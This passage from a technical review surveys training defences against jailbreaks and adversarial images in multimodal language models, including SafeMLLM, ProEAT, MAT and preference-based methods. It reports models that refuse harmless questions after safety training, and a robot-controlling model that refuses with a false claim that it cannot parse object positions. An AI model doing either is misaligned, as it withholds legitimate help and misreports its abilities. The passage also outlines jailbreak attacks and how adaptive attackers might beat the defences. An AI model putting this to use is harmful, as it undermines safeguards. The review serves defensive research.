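The R2D2 and CAT baselines were at a disadvantage because Yin and colleagues applied each to the language model alone, then reconnected it to the vision encoder and the old projector. SafeMLLM trained the projector and language model together and included real images in its utility data. The comparison therefore shows that text-only training is not enough for a multimodal model, but it does not show how much of SafeMLLM's lead comes from its new attack.

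The averages seem to have changed in the CVPR version. According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, SafeMLLM now reduces the average success rate of ImgJP from 51.3% to 5.2%, of GCG from 33.8% to zero and of FigStep from 38% to 1%. Papernotes gives the same LLaVA results as before for these three attacks, so the differences must come from the other models. The new averages are somewhat less favourable to SafeMLLM on images but lead to the same overall judgement.

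### Which parts of the training matter

Yin and colleagues removed parts of SafeMLLM one at a time and attacked the resulting 13B models with ImgJP. They removed each loss from the attack and update steps together, so the results do not separate its effects on the two. The numbers are success rates (%):

| Removed from training | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
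| $P^h$, the vectors before the request | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| $P^t$, the vectors after the request | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Target loss | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Contrastive loss | 23 | 18 | 0 |

The contrastive loss matters most on average. Without it, ImgJP's success rises by 13.7 points. Removing $P^h$ also raises it considerably, at least for InstructBLIP, as one would expect if these vectors stand in for an adversarial image. Removing $P^t$ hardly matters here, but ImgJP is an image attack and has no suffix, so GCG would have been a better test of what $P^t$ contributes.

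None of the removals has much effect on LLaVA. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its language model, Vicuna 1.5, which already had some safety training. That training did not protect the original 13B LLaVA from ImgJP, which succeeded 59% of the time, but the training may have made refusals easier to reinforce.

Models trained with the contrastive loss alone also often produced garbled text, such as the word "safe" over and over, because both the refusal and the affirmative opening had become very unlikely. This can happen when training relies only on the difference d. Restoring the target loss fixed the problem.

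The value of λ and the length of the perturbation matrices made less difference. On the 13B MiniGPT-4, protection improved as λ rose to 0.1, but ImgJP's success varied by only two points between 0.1 and 10. Longer matrices also improved protection, although 64 vectors on each side worked less well than 32. Yin and colleagues suggest that so many vectors make training harder, and chose eight to balance protection and speed.

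### Refusing harmless requests

Jailbreak training can make a model refuse too much, and the utility loss is SafeMLLM's main protection against this. Yin and colleagues asked the 13B models 100 ordinary questions about images and had GPT-4 Turbo score the answers from 1 to 10. Removing the utility loss lowered the average score from 6.81 to 2.10 on MiniGPT-4 and from 7.34 to 1.97 on InstructBLIP.

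The low scores came from refusals. When asked how many sinks were in a bathroom, one model replied that it had to prioritise safety and could not provide that information. A question about why a street might be named after the singer Mel Tormé led to a refusal that mentioned honouring people who had engaged in harmful activities. The defence loss rewards refusal in every example it covers, so training on that loss alone does not teach a model to distinguish a question about sinks from one about weapons.

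Removing the utility loss lowered LLaVA's score only from 7.45 to 7.29, but Papernotes reports a much larger drop on MM-Vet, from 37.8 to 21.6. MM-Vet is a benchmark of 217 questions that test skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing mathematics.

With the utility loss, SafeMLLM kept the total MM-Vet score of all six models close to the original or raised it. The 13B LLaVA improved from 36.0 to 37.8 and the 13B InstructBLIP from 27.8 to 31.3. These gains probably come from the 500 ordinary examples, which amount to a little extra instruction tuning. InstructBLIP's largest gain was in language generation, from 10.4 to 26.1. Some models still got worse at individual skills. On questions that involve reading text, the 7B InstructBLIP fell from 22.6 to 13.5 and the 13B MiniGPT-4 from 14.2 to 9.3.

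Other jailbreak training has the same problem. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also describes continuous adversarial training (CAT) as combining an adversarial loss with a utility loss. Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a variant called CAPO that needs no utility data. CAPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and aims for a fixed increase in the model's preference for refusing a harmful request. Exceeding that increase raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

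Tests can miss excessive refusals, depending on the prompts they use. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's safety tests had included the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, but its usefulness tests had not. They restored the template and wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", with the same grammar as the harmful ones. R2D2 often refused them, while models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer.

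SafeMLLM has not had a comparable test. Both of its usefulness tests use ordinary questions about images, as does its utility data. A request for a tutorial on picking one's own lock is much closer to the harmful requests used in training. This matters because training on VLGuard alone made LLaVA refuse many harmless questions that sounded alarming.

### How far the protection generalises

Yin and colleagues credit SafeMLLM with "extraordinary generalization ability", and they did test it on harmful questions from different datasets than the training questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the 100 training questions for an earlier study, while the test questions come from AdvBench, FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and a set of 40 hand-written instructions. The paper describes no check for near-duplicates between the training and test questions, which probably share many topics. But attack success rates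 this close to zero would be hard to achieve by memorising 100 questions.

The attacks differ more in how new they were to SafeMLLM. It did not train on any of the six algorithms, but ImgJP and GCG share its own attack's objective of making an affirmative opening more likely. They also use the same positions, ImgJP before the request and GCG after it. The main difference is that they must use real pixels or real tokens. GCG's suffix is also four times as long as $P^t$. The GCG result is consistent with work by Fu and colleagues, cited in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length.

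VAA and AutoDAN differ more from the attacks simulated in training. VAA optimises for toxic sentences instead of agreement with the request, and AutoDAN surrounds the request with a readable story or role.

FigStep is the most demanding test of generalisation, because it involves no optimisation and puts the harmful request in the image, whereas every harmful request in SafeMLLM's training was typed. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on text-only safety examples, FigStep's success rate barely changed, so SafeMLLM's drop from 35% to zero is surprising. Training with unusual vectors in the image position may have taught the model to refuse regardless of what an image adds, or it may have taught the model to refuse FigStep's format, in which a vague prompt asks for the steps of something in the image. LLaVA's scores for reading text on MM-Vet did not fall, so it has not stopped reading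 text or begun to refuse all images that contain it. A fairer test would use FigStep images with harmless requests, such as the steps for baking bread, but Yin and colleagues did not try this.

The white-box attacks were optimised directly against the defended models, which is a much better test than reusing images or suffixes made for the undefended ones. However, Yin and colleagues kept the settings from the attacks' original papers and did not adapt any attack to SafeMLLM. ImgJP ran for only 100 steps. It succeeded 64% of the time against the undefended models, even though it could change the pixels without limit, so it was far from its full strength. More steps might have helped, as they did for the targeted attacks in the FARE experiments.

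Each of these attacks also produced only one image or suffix per model. GCG's zero out of 100 on a given model therefore means that one suffix failed on 100 requests, not that 100 separate attempts to find a suffix failed. A second run from a different starting point might have succeeded more often. AutoDAN makes a separate attempt for each request, so its near-zero result is more convincing.

An attacker who knew how SafeMLLM works could optimise an image and a suffix together, which Yin and colleagues describe as a route to the worst-case attack but do not test. The attacker could also add the contrastive loss to ImgJP, so that the image suppresses refusals as well as encouraging agreement, or aim for an opening unlike the affirmative replies in the training data. During training, the models learned to give refusals a high probability despite newly optimised perturbation vectors, but those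 vectors were optimised for only 40 steps and on the training questions.

SafeMLLM uses only the embedding attack, but other researchers have started to mix kinds of attack during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes MixAT, which adds some attacks on real tokens to embedding attacks and takes about as long as CAT. This follows Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that training should cover several different attacks.

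All six models in the 2025 paper date from 2023. Their language models are Llama 2 and early versions of Vicuna, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Current models have had much more safety training and process images in greater detail, so the method might be easier or harder to apply to them.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that SafeMLLM may not work against attacks through audio or video. $P^h$ could in principle stand in for those inputs too, in a model that turns them into vectors and places them before the question, but nobody has reported testing this. This matters because Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* that jailbreaks through video were significantly more effective than those through images.

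Yin and colleagues' other stated limitation is that SafeMLLM addresses only jailbreaks. Its vision encoder is unchanged, so a small perturbation can still move an image's embedding as far as it could before. SafeMLLM does not train the model to describe attacked images correctly, and Yin and colleagues do not test whether it can.

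## ProEAT: training the projector and the language model together

ProEAT, published in 2025, updates the projector and language model together. It trains them against actual attacked images and adversarial text suffixes, whereas SafeMLLM uses vectors that stand in for an attacked image. ProEAT also adopts FARE's penalty on the distance between clean and attacked vectors, but measures that distance after the projector instead of after the encoder.

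Its developers later renamed the method E²AT, for "efficient end-to-end adversarial training". In the abstract of the renamed version, they claim an average lead of 34% over existing defences. All the results below come from the ProEAT version, whose main table shows a lead of 20 to 23 percentage points over the average of the other defences. The 34% figure must come from different experiments or a different calculation.

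### A loss on the projector's output

ProEAT leaves the vision encoder unchanged and trains the projector with the loss

$$L_{\text{projector}} = \left\| F_p(x_{\text{adv}}) - F_p(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $F_p(x)$ is the projector's output vectors for the clean image $x$, and $F_p(x_{\text{adv}})$ is its output vectors for the attacked version. As in FARE, PGD makes the distance between them as large as possible, and training then reduces it. This applies embedding regularisation to the projector's output instead of the vision encoder's.

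Training can lower the loss by moving the clean and attacked outputs together, but the loss would also be zero if the projector gave every image the same vector. FARE prevents this by using a frozen encoder's outputs as a fixed target. ProEAT's formula has no fixed target, so the rest of the training, which uses ordinary questions about images, has to keep the projector's outputs distinct.

It is hard for the projector to repair an attacked image because it receives CLIP's embeddings after the attack has changed them. LLaVA's projector also transforms each patch vector separately, so it cannot use neighbouring patches to infer what a damaged patch showed. If noise gives a patch of a dog the same vector as a clean patch of a cat, the projector will produce the same output for both, whatever its weights.

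ProEAT's developers nevertheless report that training the projector helped more than making the encoder robust. They compared the two approaches on FigStep images and on images made with MM-SafetyBench's method, none of which contain adversarial noise. They did not test captions or answers on perturbed images, the task for which Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE, so how well the projector loss does what its formula describes is unknown.

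### Joint training on attacked images and text

The rest of the method is closer to SafeMLLM. For each harmful question, PGD changes an image by up to 8/255 to make a harmful reply more likely, and 20 steps of GCG find a suffix for the typed question that does the same. The developer then trains the projector and language model with two losses:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log p(r \mid x_{\text{adv}}, t_{\text{adv}}), \quad L_{\text{normal}} = -\log p(y \mid x, t)$$

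In the first loss, r is a refusal, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ and $t_{\text{adv}}$ are the attacked image and question. In the second, y is the correct answer to an ordinary question t about a clean image x.

The harmful questions are 520 requests from AdvBench, a collection often used to test jailbreaks. The images are ImageNet photographs unrelated to the questions, so the harmful meaning is always in the typed text. The ordinary examples come from the instruction data of either the model being trained or LLaVA.

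ProEAT adjusts the balance between the two losses during training. It keeps a moving average M of each loss, which it updates at every step t:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta) L_t$$

The weights are then

$$W_{\text{normal}} = \frac{M_{\text{normal}}}{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{adv}}}, \quad W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{adv}}}$$

If the averages are 1 for the normal loss and 3 for the adversarial loss, the weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and 3/4 = 0.75. If the current losses are also 1 and 3, the adversarial part contributes 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 to a total of 2.5, or 90%. With equal weights it would contribute 75%. Training therefore concentrates on whatever the model currently does worse. As the model learns to refuse, the adversarial average falls and the weight on the normal loss rises.

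The moving average limits how much one unusual batch can change this balance. With β at 0.9, a batch with an adversarial loss of 13 would raise the average from 3 to only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4, and the adversarial weight from 0.75 to 0.8. Without averaging, the weight would rise to 0.93. Fixed upper and lower limits also keep either weight from becoming too large or too small.

A further term subtracts a reference model's losses from those of the model being trained, and is meant to keep the trained model's behaviour close to the reference. The formula cannot do this if the reference model is frozen, because the reference losses are then constants and subtracting a constant does not change the gradient. The term would only add some weight to the two losses already in the objective.

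### Results on JailBreakV-28K

The main test uses five kinds of attack from JailBreakV-28K, three of which are text jailbreaks. "Logic" attacks overload the model with complicated reasoning, "persuasion" attacks use arguments to justify the harmful request, and "template" attacks wrap the request in a ready-made jailbreak script. The other two are the image attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

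ProEAT's developers compared their method with VLGuard, a FARE-style encoder and two defences that leave the model's weights alone. PAT (prompt adversarial tuning) places an optimised piece of text before the user's prompt. BlueSuffix passes the image and text through purifiers, which try to remove an attack before the model processes them. The table gives attack success rates (%) for the 7B LLaVA-1.5:

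| Defence | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench method | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 25 | 69 | 36 | 32 | 45.2 |
| FARE-style encoder | 68 | 28 | 64 | 34 | 25 | 43.8 |
| PAT | 36 | 11 | 64 | 37 | 25 | 34.6 |
| BlueSuffix | 21 | 5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 20.2 |
| VLGuard | 5 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |
| ProEAT | 0 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |

ProEAT has the lowest mean, but its lead over VLGuard comes entirely from the template attacks. Over the other four columns, VLGuard averages 1.5% and ProEAT 4.8%. FigStep succeeds in 18% of cases against ProEAT and in none against VLGuard.

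A likely reason is that ProEAT trains the model to refuse typed requests paired with an unrelated photograph meant to make it comply, but never shows it a harmful request inside an image. VLGuard's harmful training images, some of which contain printed words, are more like FigStep's.

### Noise and jailbreaks are different problems

The FARE-style encoder lowered the mean success rate by only 1.4 points. This is consistent with FARE's loss, which preserves the content of an unperturbed image even if that content is harmful. Typed jailbreaks do not depend on the image encoder. An encoder can therefore make a model much better at describing attacked photographs while leaving it almost as easy to jailbreak.

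VLGuard shows the reverse. It stops FigStep, but Yin and colleagues found that it did not stop ImgJP images optimised against the defended model.

Another team's results support the first half of this. In tests reported in *EVA* (2026), FigStep succeeded in 33% to 68% of cases against the undefended 7B LLaVA, depending on the question set, and never against VLGuard. In the same table, ADV-16, an attack that appears to use perturbed images, succeeded in 39% to 83% of cases without a defence and also never against VLGuard. That seems to contradict the ImgJP result, but if the attacker computed the ADV-16 images on the undefended model, they would be much easier to resist than images optimised against VLGuard itself.

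The two properties are not fully separate. On mPLUG-Owl2, another open multimodal model, a FARE-style encoder cut the success rate of FigStep from 32% to 4% and of the MM-SafetyBench method from 31% to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 65.0% to 58.4%, so the new encoder may simply have been worse at reading printed words. On Bunny, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, the same defence only reduced FigStep's success rate from 42% to 38%.

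### Unstable results for image attacks

FigStep's 18% success rate against ProEAT is uncertain. Three tables in the paper seem to describe the same LLaVA model, trained with PGD at 8/255 and GCG and scoring 57.7% on ordinary questions. FigStep's success rate is 18% in the first table, 4% in the second and 7% in the third. For the MM-SafetyBench method, the rates are 0%, 16% and 27%. These differences are larger than many of the effects the developers measured, so small gaps between versions of ProEAT are weak evidence that one version is better.

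The size of the perturbation used in training seems to matter. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255, FigStep's success rate fell from 23% to 4% and then to zero. The ProEAT paper compares the effect of the largest budget to purifying an image. But FigStep images contain no noise to purify, so a general increase in refusals seems at least as likely an explanation. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 52.9% to 57.7%, then fell to 52.4% at the largest budget.

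Tests on Bunny, with one pass over the training data, help to separate the effects of image and text attacks during training. The mean attack success rate was 7% after training with ten PGD steps and no text attack, but 27% after training with ten GCG steps and no image attack, the same as without any defence. Image-only training even protected better against typed jailbreaks, with template attacks succeeding 7% of the time, compared with 45% after text-only training. Ten steps may be too few for GCG to find a useful suffix, since each step changes only one token, whereas PGD changes the whole image at every step.

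The mean attack success rate was 9% without the projector loss and 6% without the changing weights. For the complete method, it ranged from 2% to 7%, depending on the number of attack steps. The projector loss therefore probably helps a little, while the changing weights have no clear effect on protection.

The ProEAT paper also reports a test on LLaVA that replaced GCG with an attack on the text's embeddings. FigStep then succeeded 41% of the time, slightly more than against the undefended model. SafeMLLM also attacks embeddings but stopped FigStep in tests by Yin and colleagues, so attacking embeddings does not by itself explain ProEAT's weakness here. SafeMLLM's simulated image vectors or its contrastive loss may explain the difference.

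### Accuracy and excessive refusal

The effect on ordinary performance differs between models. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about images, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA but fell from 55.4% to 54.7% for Bunny and from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2. As with SafeMLLM, the extra training on ordinary examples may explain LLaVA's gain.

The main tables seem to combine the attack success rate of one version of Bunny with the accuracy of another, which makes its results look better than they should. The mean attack success rate of 0.2% matches the model after two or three passes over the training data, but the accuracy of 54.7% matches the model after one pass, when FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. Accuracy was 52.7% after two passes and 51.3% after three.

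The wording of the refusals also affects both attack success and accuracy. When LLaVA learned a single fixed refusal, FigStep's success rate dropped to zero and that of template attacks to 1%, but accuracy also dropped, to 50.5%, because the model gave the same refusal to legitimate questions. With varied replies written by GPT-4, accuracy was 57.7%, but FigStep succeeded 18% of the time and template attacks 8%. A developer could match VLGuard on FigStep by using the fixed refusal, but the model would be less useful.

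VLGuard may reduce accuracy by a similar amount, but ProEAT's accuracy table does not include it. The paper's claim that ProEAT preserves usefulness better than VLGuard therefore has no direct support.

### MM-SafetyBench and extra training data

On the full MM-SafetyBench, ProEAT reduced LLaVA's mean attack success rate from 29% to 1%. VLGuard reduced it to zero, BlueSuffix to 4% and PAT to 22%. For this result, ProEAT's developers trained the model on questions and answers generated by GPT-4. They do not report how closely this data resembled the benchmark, so the 1% may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the benchmark's topics or format.

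The benchmark was also much easier under their scoring than under its creators' scoring. They used a LLaVA-based model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and it labelled none of the undefended model's answers as harmful in three scenarios: political lobbying, health advice and government decisions. The benchmark's creators had counted most of LLaVA's answers in these areas as unsafe. Because the undefended model already had no answers counted as harmful, these scenarios cannot show whether a defence helps.

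VLGuard's score also varies between papers. *EVA* reports that attacks using images that combine a generated picture with printed words succeed 14% of the time against VLGuard, compared with 37% against the undefended model. VLGuard's perfect score in ProEAT's table is therefore no more certain than ProEAT's near-perfect one.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Both benchmarks consist of prompts that existed before ProEAT. They represent a black-box attacker who sends a ready-made jailbreak and does not change it when the model refuses.

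ProEAT was also tested against three optimised attacks, with 100 attempts each, assuming an attacker who fully understands the defence. BAP, which attacks the image and text together, succeeded 68 times against the original LLaVA and twice against the version trained with ProEAT. GCG's successes fell from 98 to 8, and AutoDAN's from 100 to 8.

These results, particularly the one for BAP, are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because BAP's attacker controls both channels, which is the kind of attack joint training should stop. But GCG is already part of ProEAT's training, and the developers do not explain how they changed any of the attacks to exploit the defence. An attacker with full knowledge could, for example, optimise an image to make ProEAT less likely to refuse. They could also put the harmful request in the image, as in FigStep, the attack ProEAT handles least well, and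 optimise the typed suffix against the defended model.

The developers also connected LLaVA to a robotic arm and gave it three harmful commands: to place a bomb in a marked zone, put a knife on a teddy bear and put a used battery in a cup. The original model tried to carry out all three, while the trained model refused them without mentioning danger. In the bomb test, it replied that it could not parse the positions of objects, which is false, since the original model could. Without results for similar harmless commands, the test cannot show whether the model recognised the danger or had become reluctant to move objects.

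### Attacks that change an image and its caption

Attacks other than jailbreaks are also a reason to train on both channels. For example, someone who wants a product to rank higher in an image search could slightly alter both its photograph and its description. *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) presents a defence against such attacks. The paper appeared at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2026. Two of the three researchers also worked on QT-AFT, the caption-based extension of FARE.

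The basic method is multimodal adversarial training (MAT). For each image-caption pair, a text attack first replaces one word of the caption with a similar word, chosen to move the caption's embedding away from the image's. Two steps of PGD then change the image by up to 2/255 to move its embedding further from the altered caption's. The developer then trains both of CLIP's encoders to match the attacked image with the attacked caption again. Attacking the image before the text worked about equally well.

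The main test is retrieval, in which the model must find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The table gives the percentage of Flickr30k images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first. The last column gives the results under SGA, an attack that changes images and captions together, using several of each so that it does not depend on one particular pair.

| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both (SGA) |
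|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 0.6 |
| FARE | 75.9 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA, adapted to retrieval | 83.1 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 27.5 |
| MAT | 83.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 37.5 |
| MAT with extra human captions | 85.7 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 45.6 |

The comparison with the adapted TeCoA is the fairest, because FARE trains only the image encoder and does not learn retrieval. MAT resists image attacks about as well as TeCoA but scores 7.5 points higher under the text attack and 10 points higher under SGA. Protecting one channel did little to protect the other. MAT still loses more than half of its clean score when both channels are under attack.

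The method in the last row relies on one image having many correct captions. One person may write "a man with glasses" and another may mention his orange hat. A dataset with only one caption per image treats that caption as the only correct match. Waseda and colleagues added the four other human captions that Flickr30k provides for each image, and also tried captions written by InternVL and images generated from the captions.

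They conclude that extra image-caption pairs help when the image and caption match well and the additions are varied but still resemble the original data. Human captions meet all three conditions. Pictures generated from a caption alone are varied but differ too much from the original photographs. With the ALBEF model on COCO, such pictures lowered the score under SGA from 31.2% to 25.3%, while pictures generated from both the caption and the original photograph raised it to 33.2%.

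Some of the benefit comes from having more data. In a controlled experiment, CLIP trained on 30,000 original COCO pairs scored 10.8% under SGA. Adding 60,000 generated images and 60,000 human captions as separate new pairs raised this to 15.5%. Using the same additions to give each image several captions, and each caption several images, raised it to 16.3%. This pairing therefore added only 0.8 points under attack, although it added 4.4 points on clean data. The final score was about the same as with 60,000 new original pairs.

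MAT also improved retrieval with ALBEF and BLIP, which have additional components for combining images and text. On COCO under SGA, ALBEF found the right caption for 31.2% of images with MAT and 14.2% with the adapted TeCoA, while BLIP did so for 31.3% and 20.2%. Gains were smaller in visual grounding, the task of locating the part of an image that a phrase describes. Accuracy under attack on the validation set was 40.4% with MAT and 38.8% with TeCoA, but TeCoA scored slightly higher on one of the two test sets.

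The exception was captioning, where BLIP's CIDEr score under attack was 77.8 with FARE and 74.4 with MAT. The attacker can change only the image in this task, so training against altered text brings no obvious benefit. Extra human captions raised MAT's score to 83.6, which fits the evidence from QT-AFT and DAFT that captions can improve FARE's approach.

Waseda and colleagues tested their models at the same attack limits they used in training, 2/255 for images and one word for text, so it is unclear how quickly the protection weakens against larger changes. They did not test chat models or jailbreaks. MAT trains a model to keep matching an altered image with an altered caption, and this objective does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. Waseda and colleagues describe their work as the first defence against attacks on both images and text in tasks such as retrieval. However, Zhou, Bai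 and colleagues had already trained CLIP against image, text and combined attacks, and compared defences on 15 datasets, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024).

ProEAT's weakness against FigStep shows that training on both channels does not guarantee equal protection in both. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses this more directly, with a penalty that reduces the model's vulnerability in each channel and balances it between them. ProEAT's changing weights respond only to the difference between ordinary and adversarial examples, so they cannot correct a model that resists attacks through text but not through images.

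## Preference training on attacked inputs

SafeMLLM's contrastive loss trains a model to make a refusal more likely than a harmful reply. This loss is closely related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on pairs of answers. Two methods add an attacker to DPO. AdPO is meant to keep descriptions of attacked images correct, while Adversary-aware DPO is meant to stop jailbreaks.

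For each input x, DPO needs a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before the training:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

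Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how far the model must move from the reference before σ levels off and the loss has little further effect on the model.

### AdPO: rejecting the description of an attacked image

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the vision encoder, as FARE does, but computes the loss through a language model. To save computation, it uses TinyLLaVA, which joins CLIP to a 450-million-parameter language model. It then moves the retrained encoder into larger models.

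FARE's attack first perturbs each ImageNet photograph. TinyLLaVA then describes the clean and attacked versions. Its description of the clean image becomes $y_w$ and its description of the attacked image becomes $y_l$, so nobody has to label anything. One part of the loss, preferred image optimisation, is

$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}})}\right)$$

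If x shows a sandwich and the attack makes the model answer "skateboarder", this loss makes "sandwich" more likely for the clean image and "skateboarder" less likely for the attacked one.

Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same input, so identical answers cancel out. This loss uses a different image for each answer, so training can still have an effect when the two descriptions are indistinguishable, contrary to what Liu and colleagues state. If TinyLLaVA correctly describes both images as a sandwich, the loss still falls when "sandwich" becomes less likely for the attacked image.

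The other part of the loss, adversarial image optimisation, works against this by training the model to give the correct description of the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t, \quad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid y_w^{<t}, x_{\text{adv}})$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the next correct token, and sg is the stop-gradient from Sim-CLIP, which treats $p_t$ as a constant. Without sg($p_t$), this would be the usual loss for training on correct answers. With it, a token with probability 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with probability 0.1, so training does not push hard to raise the probability of very unlikely tokens. Liu and colleagues added this weighting because the usual loss tends to overfit. The full loss is $L_{\text{PIO}} + \lambda L_{\text{AIO}}$, with λ set to 1.

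### AdPO's results

The main tests put the encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and compare it with seven other ways to train CLIP. The strongest under attack was usually AdvSimplex, a 2025 method for zero-shot classification. All encoders in the table trained at 2/255. The table includes the scores that Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of *AdPO*, whose loss did not have the token weights:

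| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, 2/255 | VQA-v2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| AdvSimplex | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| AdPO, 2025 | 114.3 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 71.9 | 34.1 | 23.1 |
| AdPO, 2026 | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

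AdPO's clearest advantage is its performance on clean inputs. With AdPO, LLaVA loses almost nothing on COCO and scores 35.5% on TextVQA, compared with 31.9% with FARE-2 and 37.1% with the original CLIP. This advantage matters less if FARE's losses are small. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes them as minimal, while Liu and colleagues call the losses of earlier methods significant.

AdPO's lead under attack is less certain. The scores for CLIP and FARE match those of Schlarmann and colleagues to the decimal, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. Schlarmann and colleagues ended their attack with a round at higher numerical precision, but Liu and colleagues mention no such round in describing their attack on AdPO. If AdPO faced a weaker attack, the table overstates its lead. Malik and colleagues also argue that keeping an encoder compatible with the original CLIP, as both AdPO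 and FARE do, limits how robust it can become.

AdPO also did well in models that do not use CLIP. In Qwen2.5-VL, the caption score on attacked COCO images was 78.3 with AdPO and 61.8 with FARE. On clean images, AdPO scored 124.8, slightly above the original model's 124.3. Results for InternVL3.5 were similar. Liu and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbations in these tests.

### What preferences add to a distance penalty

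FARE and AdPO use the same attack and differ only in how they train the encoder on the attacked images. FARE penalises movement of the embedding equally in every direction. AdPO's loss depends on the description the language model writes, so the embedding can move in directions that do not change that description. FARE's loss also covers only CLIP's class token, whereas AdPO presumably trains the patch vectors that a LLaVA-style model takes as input.

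Any loss computed through a language model would have both advantages, with or without preference pairs. One of the paper's comparisons helps to separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of training through the language model. "Direct adversarial training", which seems to mean training on attacked images without preference pairs, scored 42.2% on attacked images and 66.3% on clean ones. These appear to be VQA-v2 scores at 2/255, where FARE-2 has 34.9% and 71.7%. Training through the language model therefore seems to improve robustness but reduce clean performance. The full method improves both, to 52.3% and 73.6%.

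It is unclear how much of this last gain comes from the preferences and how much from the token weights. With the usual loss instead of the weighted one, AdPO scored 41.1% under attack and 70.0% on clean images. But these scores are identical to the 2025 scores of an encoder trained at 4/255, so the comparison may mix two training budgets.

Liu and colleagues also varied λ, starting from zero, which leaves only the preference loss. Clean performance hardly changed, while robustness improved markedly as λ rose to 1. The preference loss therefore seems mainly to protect clean performance, and the loss on correct descriptions provides much of the robustness. A simpler way to protect clean performance would be to also train on correct descriptions of clean images, as SafeMLLM does with its utility loss. Liu and colleagues did not compare AdPO with this approach.

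### Adversary-aware DPO: a robust reference model

Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, trained the language model to refuse harmful requests. They abbreviate their method to ADPO, which is easy to confuse with AdPO. For each harmful request $x_T$ with an image $x_I$, PGD looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer $Y_r$ most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \log f_\theta(Y_r \mid x_I + \delta,\, x_T)$$

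Here $f_\theta$ is the model in training and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. The developer uses this attack twice. It first serves to train a robust reference model $f_{AT}$, with the loss

$$L_{\text{ref}} = -\log f_\theta(Y_p \mid x_I + \delta^*,\, x_T) - \alpha \log f_\theta(Y_{\text{util}} \mid x_I^{\text{util}},\, x_T^{\text{util}})$$

$Y_p$ is a refusal, $Y_{\text{util}}$ is the correct answer to an ordinary question about an image, and α sets the weight of ordinary questions. The developer then freezes $f_{AT}$ and trains the final model with DPO on newly attacked images:

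$$L_{\text{A-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_p \mid x_I + \delta^*, x_T)}{f_{AT}(Y_p \mid x_I, x_T)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_r \mid x_I + \delta^*, x_T)}{f_{AT}(Y_r \mid x_I, x_T)}\right)$$

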